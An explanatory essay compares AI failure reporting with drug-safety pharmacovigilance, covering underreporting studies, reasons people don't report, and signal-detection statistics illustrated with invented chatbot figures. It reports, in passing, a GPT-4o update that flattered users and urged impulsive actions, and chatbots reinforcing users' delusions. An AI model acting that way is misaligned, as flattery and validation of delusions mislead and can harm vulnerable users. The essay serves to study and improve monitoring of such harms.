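# Why reported AI failures often fail to trigger fixes

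## How a report of harm is meant to lead to a fix

People report AI failures to the companies that make the products, to public databases and to one another. A report helps only if it leads to a fix, meaning a change that makes the failure less likely to recur, such as a rollback to an earlier version, retraining, a filter, a warning or a withdrawal. Different people handle the steps between the failure and the fix, and a report can get lost at any step. Medicine faces the same problem. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale, has relied on reports from doctors since the 1960s, and researchers who want better reporting for AI often use it as a model.

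### From a bug to a repair

Complaints about Claude Code, the programming assistant of the AI company Anthropic, went through the whole chain in the spring of 2026. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour away. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning from the conversation once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn as well. The model kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the sequence of events. The harm was modest by the standards of medicine, mostly bad code and wasted hours, but the complaints went through the same steps as a drug report.

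Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. They had to recognize these as the program's failures before they could report them, since a user who blames their own instructions has nothing to report. Some reported the problems through the program's feedback command, on social media or on GitHub, where programmers file bug reports. The best-known report came from Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD. On 2 April she filed an analysis of 6,852 sessions, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

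Next, someone has to triage the report, which means sorting it by urgency, validity and responsible team. Laurenzo's report reached Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who answered her on 6 April and copied his answer to a Hacker News thread about the issue. He thanked her for the analysis and attributed what she had seen to intended settings. He wrote that one change only hid the model's reasoning from the screen, and that another, in early March, had lowered the default amount of reasoning to a level that Anthropic considered best for most users. Anyone who wanted more could switch it back. Anthropic reversed that default for everyone on 7 April. Cherny's reply did not mention the bug of 26 March.

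Grouping similar complaints proved harder than reading them. The lower default, the bug and, from 16 April, an instruction to write less each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had begun to investigate in early March, but it could not easily tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and at first neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems. Several users in the Hacker News thread had noticed nothing wrong, and one pointed to a public performance tracker that showed no drop.

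At this stage, a company needs a signal, which is a pattern in reports that suggests a possible new harm and calls for investigation. A signal does not prove what caused the harm. Someone with authority over the product then has to take it up, find the cause and change something. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the reasoning bug, which it fixed on 10 April. It withdrew the instruction to write less on 20 April. In its account, it credited the users who had sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

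After a fix, somebody should check that it worked. Fortune (2026) quoted a Claude Code user who did not trust that Anthropic had resolved everything. Such doubts can be reasonable, because a fix sometimes covers only part of the failure. In January 2026 Google removed its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, from certain searches about normal liver test results, after the Guardian had shown that the summaries ignored factors such as age and sex. According to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*, the newspaper found that reworded searches, such as "lft reference range", could still bring up a summary. Several hours after the article appeared, those searches no longer produced summaries either. Google does not comment on individual removals, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail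 Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, so outsiders had to test the fix themselves.

### How the losses multiply

Many cases of harm can be lost before they lead to a fix. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI product harms 1,000 people in the same way.

| Step | Cases left | Share kept from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | 1,000 | |
| The user notices it | 500 | 50% |
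| The user reports it | 50 | 10% |
| A person reads the report | 10 | 20% |
| The reader files it under the right harm | 5 | 50% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005, so one harm in 200 ends up in the file. The underreporting rate, which is the share of harms that never reach the reporting system, is 95% in this example. But the company also loses nine in ten of the reports it receives, and getting users to report more would not change that proportion. If someone read all 50 reports with the same accuracy, the file would hold 25 cases instead of five.

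Safety teams often investigate a pattern only after a statistic and a count of reports reach preset values, called a signal threshold. If the threshold were three reports with no other requirement, this chain would need about 600 harms to trigger an investigation. If readers split the same harm among three equally plausible labels, it can take seven filed reports, or about 1,400 harms, before any one label has three.

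Unlike the losses in this arithmetic, real losses are not random. People report some kinds of harm more readily than others, so the five surviving cases need not resemble the other 995. In software, though, a count is sometimes unnecessary, because one report with exact steps to reproduce a bug may be enough to find it.

### How drug safety came to run such a chain

Drug regulators built their version in response to disasters. More than 100 Americans died in 1937 after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had not tested for safety, and a year later Congress required evidence of safety before a drug could be sold. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of reporting harm after sale from this episode. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took in pregnancy, was found in 1961 to cause severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress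 required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 to give early warning of such hazards, according to *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, from the British medicines regulator, the MHRA. The World Health Organization followed with an international programme in 1968, and its database had received 35 million reports by July 2023, according to *Governing AI for Pharmacovigilance in Low-Income Countries*.

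Trials before sale can miss rare reactions, mainly because they are small. When a medicine gets its licence, relatively few patients have taken it, for a limited time, and a rare reaction may not show until a very large number have. Regulators therefore ask for reports of any adverse event, which is a harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. They don't ask for proof of the cause because doctors who had to provide it first would report very little.

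Most reports that come in this way are spontaneous, meaning that someone chooses to send them, rather than cases that investigators find by systematic checking. Testing Treatments notes that only doctors could file Yellow Cards at first, with nurses, pharmacists and others added later and patients in 2005. By 2022 patients and the public sent 23% of the reports that did not concern Covid vaccines, according to the Patient Safety Commissioner's *'The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated'*. In the United States, health professionals and patients may report to the FDA or to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must forward the reports it receives to the FDA as regulations specify, as the federal research centre NCATS explains in *Assist With Monitoring Safety*.

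MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance* describes what happens to a Yellow Card after it is submitted. Staff acknowledge every report and check that it identifies a patient, a reporter, a suspect medicine and a reaction. Software then looks for pairs of drug and reaction that are reported more often than expected from the background frequency of other pairs. This is a form of disproportionality analysis, which tests whether one harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on others. Pairs that meet set criteria go to physicians, pharmacists and scientists, who look for further evidence in trials, published cases and foreign databases, and occasionally ask the reporter for details. Software can also do some of the clerical work. In *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), two of them from the FDA's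 drug surveillance offices, list completeness checks, duplicate detection and the extraction of structured information among the tasks that are increasingly open to automation.

The agency that assesses the reports can also order a change. The MHRA may add warnings, restrict the uses of a medicine, make it prescription-only or, rarely, take it off the market, and it then monitors the effect. The FDA has similar powers. It can also require a company to gather more data, or conclude that the drug does not carry the risk and close the matter. US law requires the FDA to publish a list of potential signals every quarter, so outsiders can see which ones it is evaluating before it reaches a conclusion. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that a drug's appearance on the list means only that the agency is evaluating the signal.

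Most research on American drug reports uses older names for the FDA's database. The Adverse Event Reporting System (AERS) became FAERS in September 2012. On 11 March 2026, the FDA moved the data into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which also replaces VAERS, the separate database for vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*.

### Three places to report an AI failure

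An AI user has no single address of this kind. The nearest equivalent is the feedback button, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside an answer, sometimes with room for a comment. The feedback goes to the company, which alone decides what to do with it and may use it without anyone reading it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used thumbs data as a reward in training a new version of its model.

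An incident database records harms, or near-harms, linked to AI systems. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, while a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gathers news stories. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) object that the entries are typically news events about any AI system, so adding them up gives little more than rough frequencies. The people who run these databases also have no control over the products.

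A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws within a published scope. It is one form of flaw disclosure, in which people report a defect to the party able to fix it, under agreed rules on timing and publication. Those who run bounties typically handle reports one at a time, without examining what many reports together would show about the system.

Dai and colleagues want a mechanism that collects individual reports on one particular system, aggregates them over time and ties certain results to action. VAERS did this for vaccines, but Dai and colleagues know of no public equivalent in mainstream use for AI.

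### How far the comparison with drugs goes

The case for monitoring a product after release applies well to AI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company's tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) bases its support for adverse event reporting on the same point, that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm. Voluntary reporting also has the same weakness in both fields, since many people never report.

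A regulator can pool many years of reports on a drug because the drug stays the same substance for decades. AI products change much faster. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and Anthropic's instruction to write less was in force for four days. A report on an AI product is hard to use without the date and version, and by the time similar reports have accumulated, the version they describe may have been replaced.

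Inconsistent wording also makes reports hard to group. The FDA codes adverse events using MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, so that software can count two doctors' descriptions of the same reaction together. No vocabulary for AI failures is as widely used. Claude Code users wrote that the model had become lazy, forgetful or "dumb", and any of those words could describe several different faults. Gailmard and colleagues would start with a narrow set of severe, clearly defined events, because broad criteria bring in so many low-priority reports that the serious ones are hard to find. That seems sensible for a public system with a small staff, although it would have excluded nearly every complaint about Claude Code.

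In other respects AI companies are much better placed than drug makers. A drug maker knows roughly how many packs it has sold, but not who took the pills or what happened next. A company that runs a chatbot often holds the full transcript of the conversation where the failure occurred. It can also count conversations, which gives it the denominator it needs to turn reports into a rate. It can even search for failures that nobody reported. Anthropic's Clio system sorts batches of conversations into clusters to find unexpected patterns of use.

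However, access to the transcripts is limited. In *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that, during some earlier faults, privacy controls restricted engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. Organizations outside the company have far less access, so a charity or public agency that collected reports on a chatbot would know almost nothing beyond what the reports contained.

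An AI model can be repaired faster than any regulator could remove a drug from pharmacies. OpenAI finished releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

But a rollback works only when an earlier version lacks the fault. Dai and colleagues contrast this episode with reports from around the same time of users who had developed "spiritual delusions" in long exchanges with ChatGPT. Many of those cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them and undoing it would not have been enough. Some faults come from training itself, and the available fixes can cause new problems. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, tends to write at length. One of several remedies was an instruction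 to write no more than 25 words between actions. Anthropic had tested the instruction for weeks without finding a problem, but in a broader set of tests run after users complained, it lowered the score on one test by 3%.

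## Studies of how many harmful drug reactions are never reported

Researchers have often measured how many harmful drug reactions go unreported. They first search for every such reaction in a group of patients, for example by reading all the records of a hospital ward. They then count how many also reached the spontaneous reporting system. If they find 200 reactions and the regulator has reports on 12, the underreporting rate is 188 divided by 200, or 94%.

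Estimates of how many harmful reactions go unreported depend on how accurately investigators identify the reactions. Reporting looks better than it is if they miss cases, and worse if they count harms that the drug did not cause. They also have to decide who must receive a report for it to count. Some studies accept a note to the hospital's own drug safety staff, which is easier to send than a form to a national regulator.

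### The 94% median

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, searched for studies of any design that estimated underreporting and found 37, from 12 countries, with 43 estimates in total. The median underreporting rate, which is the figure most later papers cite, was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

| Studies | Median underreporting rate |
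|---|---|
| All 37 studies | 94% |
| General practice, all reactions | 95% |
| General practice, more serious reactions | 80% |
| Hospitals, more serious reactions | 95% |
| One serious reaction to one drug (19 studies) | 85% |

In five of the ten general practice studies, doctors reported serious reactions more reliably, but four in five serious reactions still went unreported. In five of the eight hospital studies, the share of serious reactions that went unreported stayed at 95%. Overall, under-reporting did not differ significantly between hospitals and general practice.

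Rates from 82% to 98% imply very different amounts of harm. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions. At 82% it represents fewer than six, and at 98% it represents 50. An estimate of the total reactions behind 100 reports could therefore reasonably be anywhere from about 560 to 5,000, and half of the results lie outside even that range.

### What happens with severe reactions

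Toxic epidermal necrolysis is among the hardest drug reactions to overlook. The skin comes off in sheets, as in a bad burn, and about a third of patients die. Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, counted cases in Canada from 1995 to 2000. The national reporting programme had received 25 reports, while hospital discharge records pointed to 674 cases, a reporting rate of about 4%.

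The estimate of 674 cases is unreliable, though. Canadian hospitals used one code for toxic epidermal necrolysis and two related skin conditions, and recorded it for 4,349 discharges. To estimate how many of these were toxic epidermal necrolysis, Mittmann and colleagues used data from the reporting programme, where the disease accounted for 25 of 161 reports on the three conditions, or 15.5%. This makes the calculation circular, because dividing 25 by 15.5% of 4,349 gives the same answer as dividing 161 by 4,349. The 4% is therefore the reporting rate for all three conditions together. If doctors report toxic epidermal necrolysis, the deadliest of the three, more readily than the others, there were fewer than 674 cases and its reporting rate was higher.

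The known incidence of the disease also suggests fewer cases. Mittmann and colleagues cite 0.4 to 1.3 cases per million people a year, or roughly 70 to 230 cases over the six years in a country of about 30 million. On that basis, the 25 reports would cover between 11% and 35% of cases.

But data from the burn units, where doctors usually treat these patients, suggest a lower reporting rate. Fourteen of Canada's 22 units responded, and they had admitted 250 cases. Dividing the 25 reports by those 250 cases gives 10%, but when Mittmann and colleagues compared the two lists by age, sex, place and date, they found at most three possible matches. That would mean only about 1% of the burn-unit patients had a report, though the comparison may have missed some matches because a third of the reports gave no location. Estimates from this one study of one disease therefore range from 1% to 35%, depending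 on how one counts the cases, and even 35% would be poor for a reaction this severe.

Some hospitals report a much larger share of reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a study from one Australian centre where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. The Australian figures for anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction, were lower, at 47.5% of 80 patients who reacted to drugs other than antimicrobials and 43.7% of 222 episodes triggered by antimicrobials. Those last reports went to the hospitals' own systems. Aung and colleagues do not specify who received the reports on skin reactions, so the 71.6% may not be comparable with the Canadian 4%.

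In *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024) read the records of 500 randomly chosen patients who had stayed at a heart and lung hospital in Quebec between 2018 and 2021. They identified 302 serious adverse events, including 17 deaths, and found no record that anyone had reported any of them to Health Canada, the national regulator. Canada had made such reports compulsory for hospitals in December 2019, but the sample showed no change afterwards.

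According to an internal register, hospital staff did report 76 serious events in the two years after the law took effect, out of some 32,000 hospital stays. The sample had about 0.6 serious events per stay, so staff would have reported roughly one serious event in 250. That comparison makes the hospital's reporting look worse than it should, because Lavallée and colleagues counted any undesirable medical event in a patient on medication unless there was proof of another cause. People in a heart hospital have many such events because they are ill, and their doctors may have had good reason not to suspect a drug.

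### More reports, but not of serious harm

The studies behind the 94% date from 1969 to 2004, according to Lavallée and colleagues, and patients now report far more than they did then. In *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) divided each year's German reports, excluding those for vaccines, by the number of patients with at least one outpatient prescription that year. The rate rose from 4.1 reports per 10,000 patients in 2012 to 10.1 in 2021. Most of the increase came from consumer reports of non-serious reactions, the rate of which grew 32.5-fold. The rate for serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 until 2020 and fell to 2.5 in 2021.

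Much of the rise probably reflects a rule change. The overall rate more than doubled, from 5.6 in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018, just after the European Union began requiring drug companies to forward non-serious reports to its central database. Companies may already have been receiving many such reports before the change.

Dubrall and colleagues suspect that most of the older studies of underreporting are out of date. Their own figures cannot replace those studies, because they counted reports per patient treated and did not count unreported reactions. However, the rate of reports for serious reactions stayed flat, which gives no reason to think that reporting of these reactions has improved.

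### Why people do not report

In 1976 the British physician William Inman proposed a list of reasons why doctors fail to report harmful drug reactions, later known as the "seven deadly sins". The list was revised in 1986 and 1996, and recent reviews differ slightly on which seven belong on it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) used an expanded version of the list to sort the findings of 65 studies. These were the main reasons, with the share of studies that mentioned each and the average share of respondents who gave it.

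| Reason | Meaning | Studies | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not recognizing a reaction, or not knowing what to report, where or how | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, postponing, forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Belief that drugs on sale are safe and their serious reactions already known | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
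| Insecurity | Belief that it is nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was responsible | 34% | 34% |
| No form | No report form at hand | 34% | 37% |
| Legal worries | Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | Belief that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 28% | 24% |
| No feedback | No response to earlier reports | 9% | 29% |

The share of studies that mention a given reason for not reporting depends partly on what researchers chose to ask. Few studies mention lack of feedback, for example, but in those that do, 29% of respondents blame it, about as many as blame complacency. Not having a reporting form ranks well below ignorance by number of studies, but almost level with it by number of respondents.

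Diffidence and insecurity are a particular problem for drug safety because doctors with these attitudes wait for certainty that regulators do not require.

All of this evidence is self-reported, and the surveys may miss the people who report the fewest reactions, because someone who ignores report forms may well ignore questionnaires too. Response rates were as low as 16%, and none of the 65 studies described the people who had not responded.

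Researchers have studied reporting by patients much less. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found only 13 studies. Ignorance was a reason for not reporting in ten of them, and complacency and lethargy in six each. Between 11% and 73% of patients gave ignorance as a reason, depending on the study. Some patients thought that reporting was the doctor's job, or had seen a doctor who played down the reaction. Three studies found that people with more education were more likely to report, so patient reports may provide little information about harm to people with less schooling.

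### Trials of ways to raise reporting

If doctors don't report because they don't know how, teaching them should help. *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2006) tested this on all National Health System doctors in northern Portugal. The researchers divided the doctors by area into 15 groups and randomly assigned four groups, with 1,388 doctors in total, to one-hour teaching visits between March and July 2004. The 5,063 doctors in the other groups received no visits.

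Over the next 13 to 16 months, the visits raised reporting about tenfold relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 27.5). Reports of serious reactions rose about sixfold. The effect was largest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for 12 months.

The tenfold increase is less impressive because reporting started so low. Before the visits, the doctors who later received them sent 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, or one per doctor every 130 years. The visits added about 90 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, raising the rate to roughly one per doctor every ten years.

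Later estimates of the effect are smaller. *Interventions to improve spontaneous adverse drug reaction reporting* (Paudyal, Al-hamid and colleagues, 2020) pooled five randomized trials, four from Portugal and one from Spain, and found a 3.5-fold increase (confidence interval 1.8 to 7.1). It rated none of the trials as having a low risk of bias. One weakness was that doctors in the two groups may have talked to each other. *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Chiang, Rode and Sarkar, 2025) cites another review that found a threefold rise across five studies of teaching combined with report forms and reminder cards.

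Paudyal and colleagues left two Swedish trials out of their average, partly because these used letters and emails without personal contact. *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions* (Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt, 2011) describes one of them. The researchers sent three one-page letters to the doctors and nurses of 77 primary care units and none to 74 other units. The units that received letters submitted an average of 1.0 reports each, compared with 0.7 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A regulator that only sends letters should therefore not expect a 3.5-fold increase in reporting.

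The effect of teaching also fades, although reviewers disagree about how fast. Paudyal and colleagues concluded that the gains were no longer significant after 12 months. Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance*, looked at workshops separately and found that the odds of reporting were 17 times those of the control group at four months, four times at eight months and about three times, still a significant difference, at 16 months. The effect of telephone calls on total reports was significant only at four months. In *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, an Israeli trial, one medical centre ran a campaign of posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders. During the campaign, the odds of reporting there were 74 times those at two control centres, but reporting then gradually declined. Doctors presumably did not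 forget how to file a report within a few months, so ignorance cannot have been the only obstacle.

Making reporting easier may have a more lasting effect. Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues (2025) trained health workers at 367 facilities that treat people with HIV, and also introduced a smartphone app for reporting at half of them (*Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda*). The facilities with the app sent 1.7 times as many reports as the others, after adjustment for patient numbers and length of follow-up, and the app still had an effect at 24 months.

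However, the increase in Uganda was mainly in reports of minor harm, as in Germany. Reports of non-serious reactions roughly doubled, while reports of serious ones rose by 22%, which could have been due to chance. Kiguba and colleagues suggest that health workers tend to report serious reactions whatever the reporting method. Even so, more than half of the facilities sent no reports at all during follow-up, which typically lasted about three years. Many reports of serious reactions also lacked details needed to judge the cause, such as the date the reaction began.

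Money seems to increase reporting more than teaching does, but the evidence for it is weaker. Paudyal and colleagues list increases ranging from 59%, in a study that handed out lottery tickets, to 855%, in a Chinese hospital that introduced rewards and penalties. None of these studies was a randomized trial, so other changes at the same time may explain part of the rise.

### Publicity, lawsuits and new drugs

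The number of reports can also change when the amount of harm does not. Lawsuits over the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil are an extreme case. According to *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, the odds that an American report mentioned osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, were 158 times as high for this drug as for the comparison drugs. The ratio fell to 6.3 when the researchers kept only reports from health professionals, and litigation had produced many of the others. It was 10.5 in Japanese reports and 6.2 in Canadian ones, though the Canadian figure rests on only three cases. All these ratios are well above one, so the drug may deserve investigation, but the association looks about 25 times stronger in the full set of American reports than in those from professionals.

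Media coverage and warning letters to doctors can increase reporting too, as Dubrall and colleagues note. Attention to one product may also reduce reporting on others. German doctors sent fewer reports on ordinary drugs in 2021, when Covid vaccines were new. One proposed explanation is that busy doctors prioritized vaccine reactions, though patients may also have seen their doctors less often during the pandemic. General publicity for reporting seems to achieve less. A campaign in Scottish pharmacies encouraging patients to file Yellow Cards did not significantly increase reports from the public, according to Paudyal and colleagues.

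New drugs attract more reports than old ones, partly because regulators ask for more. Australia's regulator requires reports of all suspected adverse events with new products but is more selective about established ones. Doctors have similar priorities. Aung and colleagues cite a survey of physicians in which serious, previously unknown reactions to a new drug were the most likely to be reported, at 81%, compared with 73% for the same kind of reaction to an established drug. Three quarters of the physicians gave a reaction already being well known as a reason not to report it.

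Reports on a drug can therefore fall as it ages even if it harms just as many people, and a newer rival can look more dangerous than it is. Uneven reporting distorts statistical comparisons between drugs more than an equal loss of reports across all drugs would.

### What an AI version of these studies would need

People often repeat the 94% figure without its qualifications. It is a median, but Paudyal and colleagues write that "up to 94%" of reactions go unreported, which treats it as a maximum, and Costa and colleagues write that "more than 94%" do, which treats it as a minimum. The figure summarizes old and very different studies, and the rate for any particular drug, reaction or hospital may be far from it.

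There is even less reason to apply it to AI. Most of the drug studies concern health professionals who recognize a medical condition and fill in a form for an authority. A chatbot user can complain with one click, which should make reporting more common, but may never find out that an answer was wrong. Nobody can work out from the drug figures which of these differences matters more. How often users press a feedback button would not answer this either, since most conversations contain no harm to report.

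A comparable study of a chatbot would have to start with a random sample of conversations, including those that nobody complained about. Reviewers would need a definition of the harm narrow enough for two of them to agree on most cases. They would also have to follow up with some users, because a person who acts on bad medical advice may come to harm long after the conversation ends. They would then have to look for each case everywhere the user could have reported it, including feedback buttons, support tickets and public databases. They should give separate results for serious and minor harm, since the German and Ugandan figures show that total reporting can rise a great deal while serious reports barely increase.

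Such a study would take a lot of work if the harm were rare. If one conversation in 1,000 contained the harm, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 conversations to find 100 cases. If users had reported five of those, the underreporting rate would be 95%, with a confidence interval from about 89% to 98%. Software could pick out suspicious conversations first, but reviewers would still need to read a sample of the rest to estimate how many cases it had missed.

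An AI company would find the matching much easier than Mittmann and colleagues did, because it can often link a complaint to the exact conversation. Outside researchers would need the company to share both the complaints and the conversations.

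## The statistics that turn reports into a warning signal

A safety team cannot tell how common a harm is by counting reports, because so much harm goes unreported. The team often doesn't know how many people used the product either. Disproportionality analysis tries to avoid both problems by comparing reports only with other reports.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a public agency collects complaints about chatbots. It has 400 reports on model A, 12 of which describe the chatbot reinforcing a user's delusions, and 6,000 reports on other models, 30 of which describe the same harm. These numbers are invented, but drug regulators use the same arithmetic.

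| | Reinforced delusions | Any other complaint | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| Other models | c = 30 | d = 5,970 | 6,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares. Delusions account for 3% of the reports on model A and 0.5% of the reports on the others, so the PRR is 6:

PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)) = 0.03 / 0.005 = 6

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. It divides a/b by c/d, which equals ad/bc, and here it comes to 6.15. The two measures nearly agree when the harm makes up a small share of all reports.

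A high ratio can arise by chance, so analysts also run a chi-squared test. Of the 6,400 reports, 42 mention delusions. If the model made no difference, about 2.6 of the 400 reports on model A would mention them, but 12 do. The test takes the gap between the actual and expected number in each of the four cells, squares it, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results. The total is about 36, or about 32 with the correction for small numbers that some regulators apply. Chance alone would produce a total above 4 less than 5% of the time.

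*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the most common signal thresholds. One rule requires a PRR of at least 2, a chi-squared value of at least 4 and at least three reports. Another requires the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the PRR or ROR to be above 1, with at least three reports, or sometimes five. Model A meets both rules, and the confidence interval for its ROR runs from 3.1 to 12.1.

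A PRR describes the mix of complaints, which depends on what people choose to report, so a PRR of 6 does not mean that model A is six times as likely to reinforce a delusion. Cutroneo and colleagues note that researchers who compared such ratios with relative risks from proper studies of patients found only a weak to moderate correlation. The specialists who review a signal therefore also check whether the reaction is already on the drug's label and whether the individual reports are convincing.

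### Small counts

Ratios based on a few reports are unstable. If an analyst expects 0.02 reports of a rare harm and one arrives, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 50. In a database with thousands of products and harms, this will happen often. Bayesian measures reduce this problem by starting with the assumption that the product and the harm are unrelated, and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. *Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data* calls the effect "shrinkage", because it pulls estimates from small counts back towards no association.

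The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports. It is zero when a pair is reported as often as expected, and each doubling of the ratio adds one. *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib* uses a simple form of shrinkage that adds 0.5 to both counts. For model A, the ratio falls only from 4.6 to 12.5/3.125, or 4, which gives an IC of 2. For the single report of the rare harm, it falls from 50 to 1.5/0.52, or about 2.9. Analysts look for an IC whose lower 95% limit is above zero, which hardly ever happens with only one report.

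The other common Bayesian measure is the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM). Software first estimates from the whole database how widely the ratios of observed to expected reports vary. It then adjusts each ratio towards the typical range, making larger adjustments to ratios based on fewer reports. A usual threshold is a lower limit of at least 2 for the 90% interval. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, the FDA applies this method to its own reports, while the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses the IC for the World Health Organization's database.

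### What underreporting does to the ratio

Suppose that model A reinforced the delusions of 200 users. The 12 reports then represent 6% of cases, which matches the median underreporting rate of 94% in the drug studies. Now suppose reporting falls to one sixth of its previous level for every model and type of complaint. The agency would have about 67 reports on model A, two of them about delusions, and 1,000 on other models, five of them about delusions. The PRR would still be 6, and the lower limit for the ROR would still be above 1, at about 1.2. But the agency would miss the signal because it requires at least three reports. At this reporting rate of 1%, it would take about 300 harmed users to produce a third report.

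An even fall across all complaints is the most favorable case, but reports about delusions are unlikely to follow that pattern. A user whose chatbot refuses to write a cover letter knows immediately that something is wrong, while a user whose chatbot has confirmed a delusion may think it is right and see nothing to report. The next two scenarios in the table therefore cut only the reports about delusions to a sixth and keep all other complaints at their original level.

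| Scenario | Delusion reports, model A | Delusion reports, other models | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 12 of 400 | 30 of 6,000 | 6.0 |
| All reporting falls to a sixth | 2 of 67 | 5 of 1,000 | 6.0 |
| Delusion reports fall on every model | 2 of 390 | 5 of 5,975 | 6.1 |
| Delusion reports fall on model A only | 2 of 390 | 30 of 6,000 | 1.0 |

When victims are equally unaware of failures on every model, the number of reports falls but the ratio stays the same, so more data would eventually make up for the missing reports. But if model A is more convincing than its rivals, its users are the least likely to notice failures, and the ratio drops to 1. More data would not fix this, and model A would look safer than it is.

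For this reason, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using these ratios to compare drugs unless someone has shown that people report harm from each drug equally readily. They also warn against treating a low ratio as reassuring, since it may only mean that more cases of that harm go unreported. News-based records of AI incidents probably have a similar bias. They over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse harms, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). They may therefore miss a delusion that grows over months of conversation until it ends in an emergency.

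### Masking

Reports on another product can also hide a signal. Suppose the agency's database also includes 1,500 reports on model B, a companion app in the middle of a scandal, and 300 of them concern delusions. The comparison group for model A now has 330 delusion reports out of 7,500, or 4.4%. Model A's share is still 3%, so its PRR falls from 6 to 0.7. Drug safety specialists call this masking. Analysts can test for it by leaving out model B and recalculating the ratio.

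Other complaints about model A can have a similar effect. If a broken login page brings in 1,000 more reports on model A, delusions make up 12 of its 1,400 reports and the PRR drops to 1.7, below the threshold.

*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, the study in which lawsuits had inflated the figures for an HIV drug, also indicates how strong masking can be. The study used 34 control drugs, such as antihistamines and statins, that have no plausible link to osteonecrosis (the death of bone tissue). Their RORs should have been close to 1, but all were lower, with a median of 0.16. This was partly because a few drugs with very many osteonecrosis reports had raised the level that every other drug was compared with. Removing those drugs multiplied the other estimates by about 2.35. That would bring the typical control to only about 0.4, so something else must also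 have kept the ratios down.

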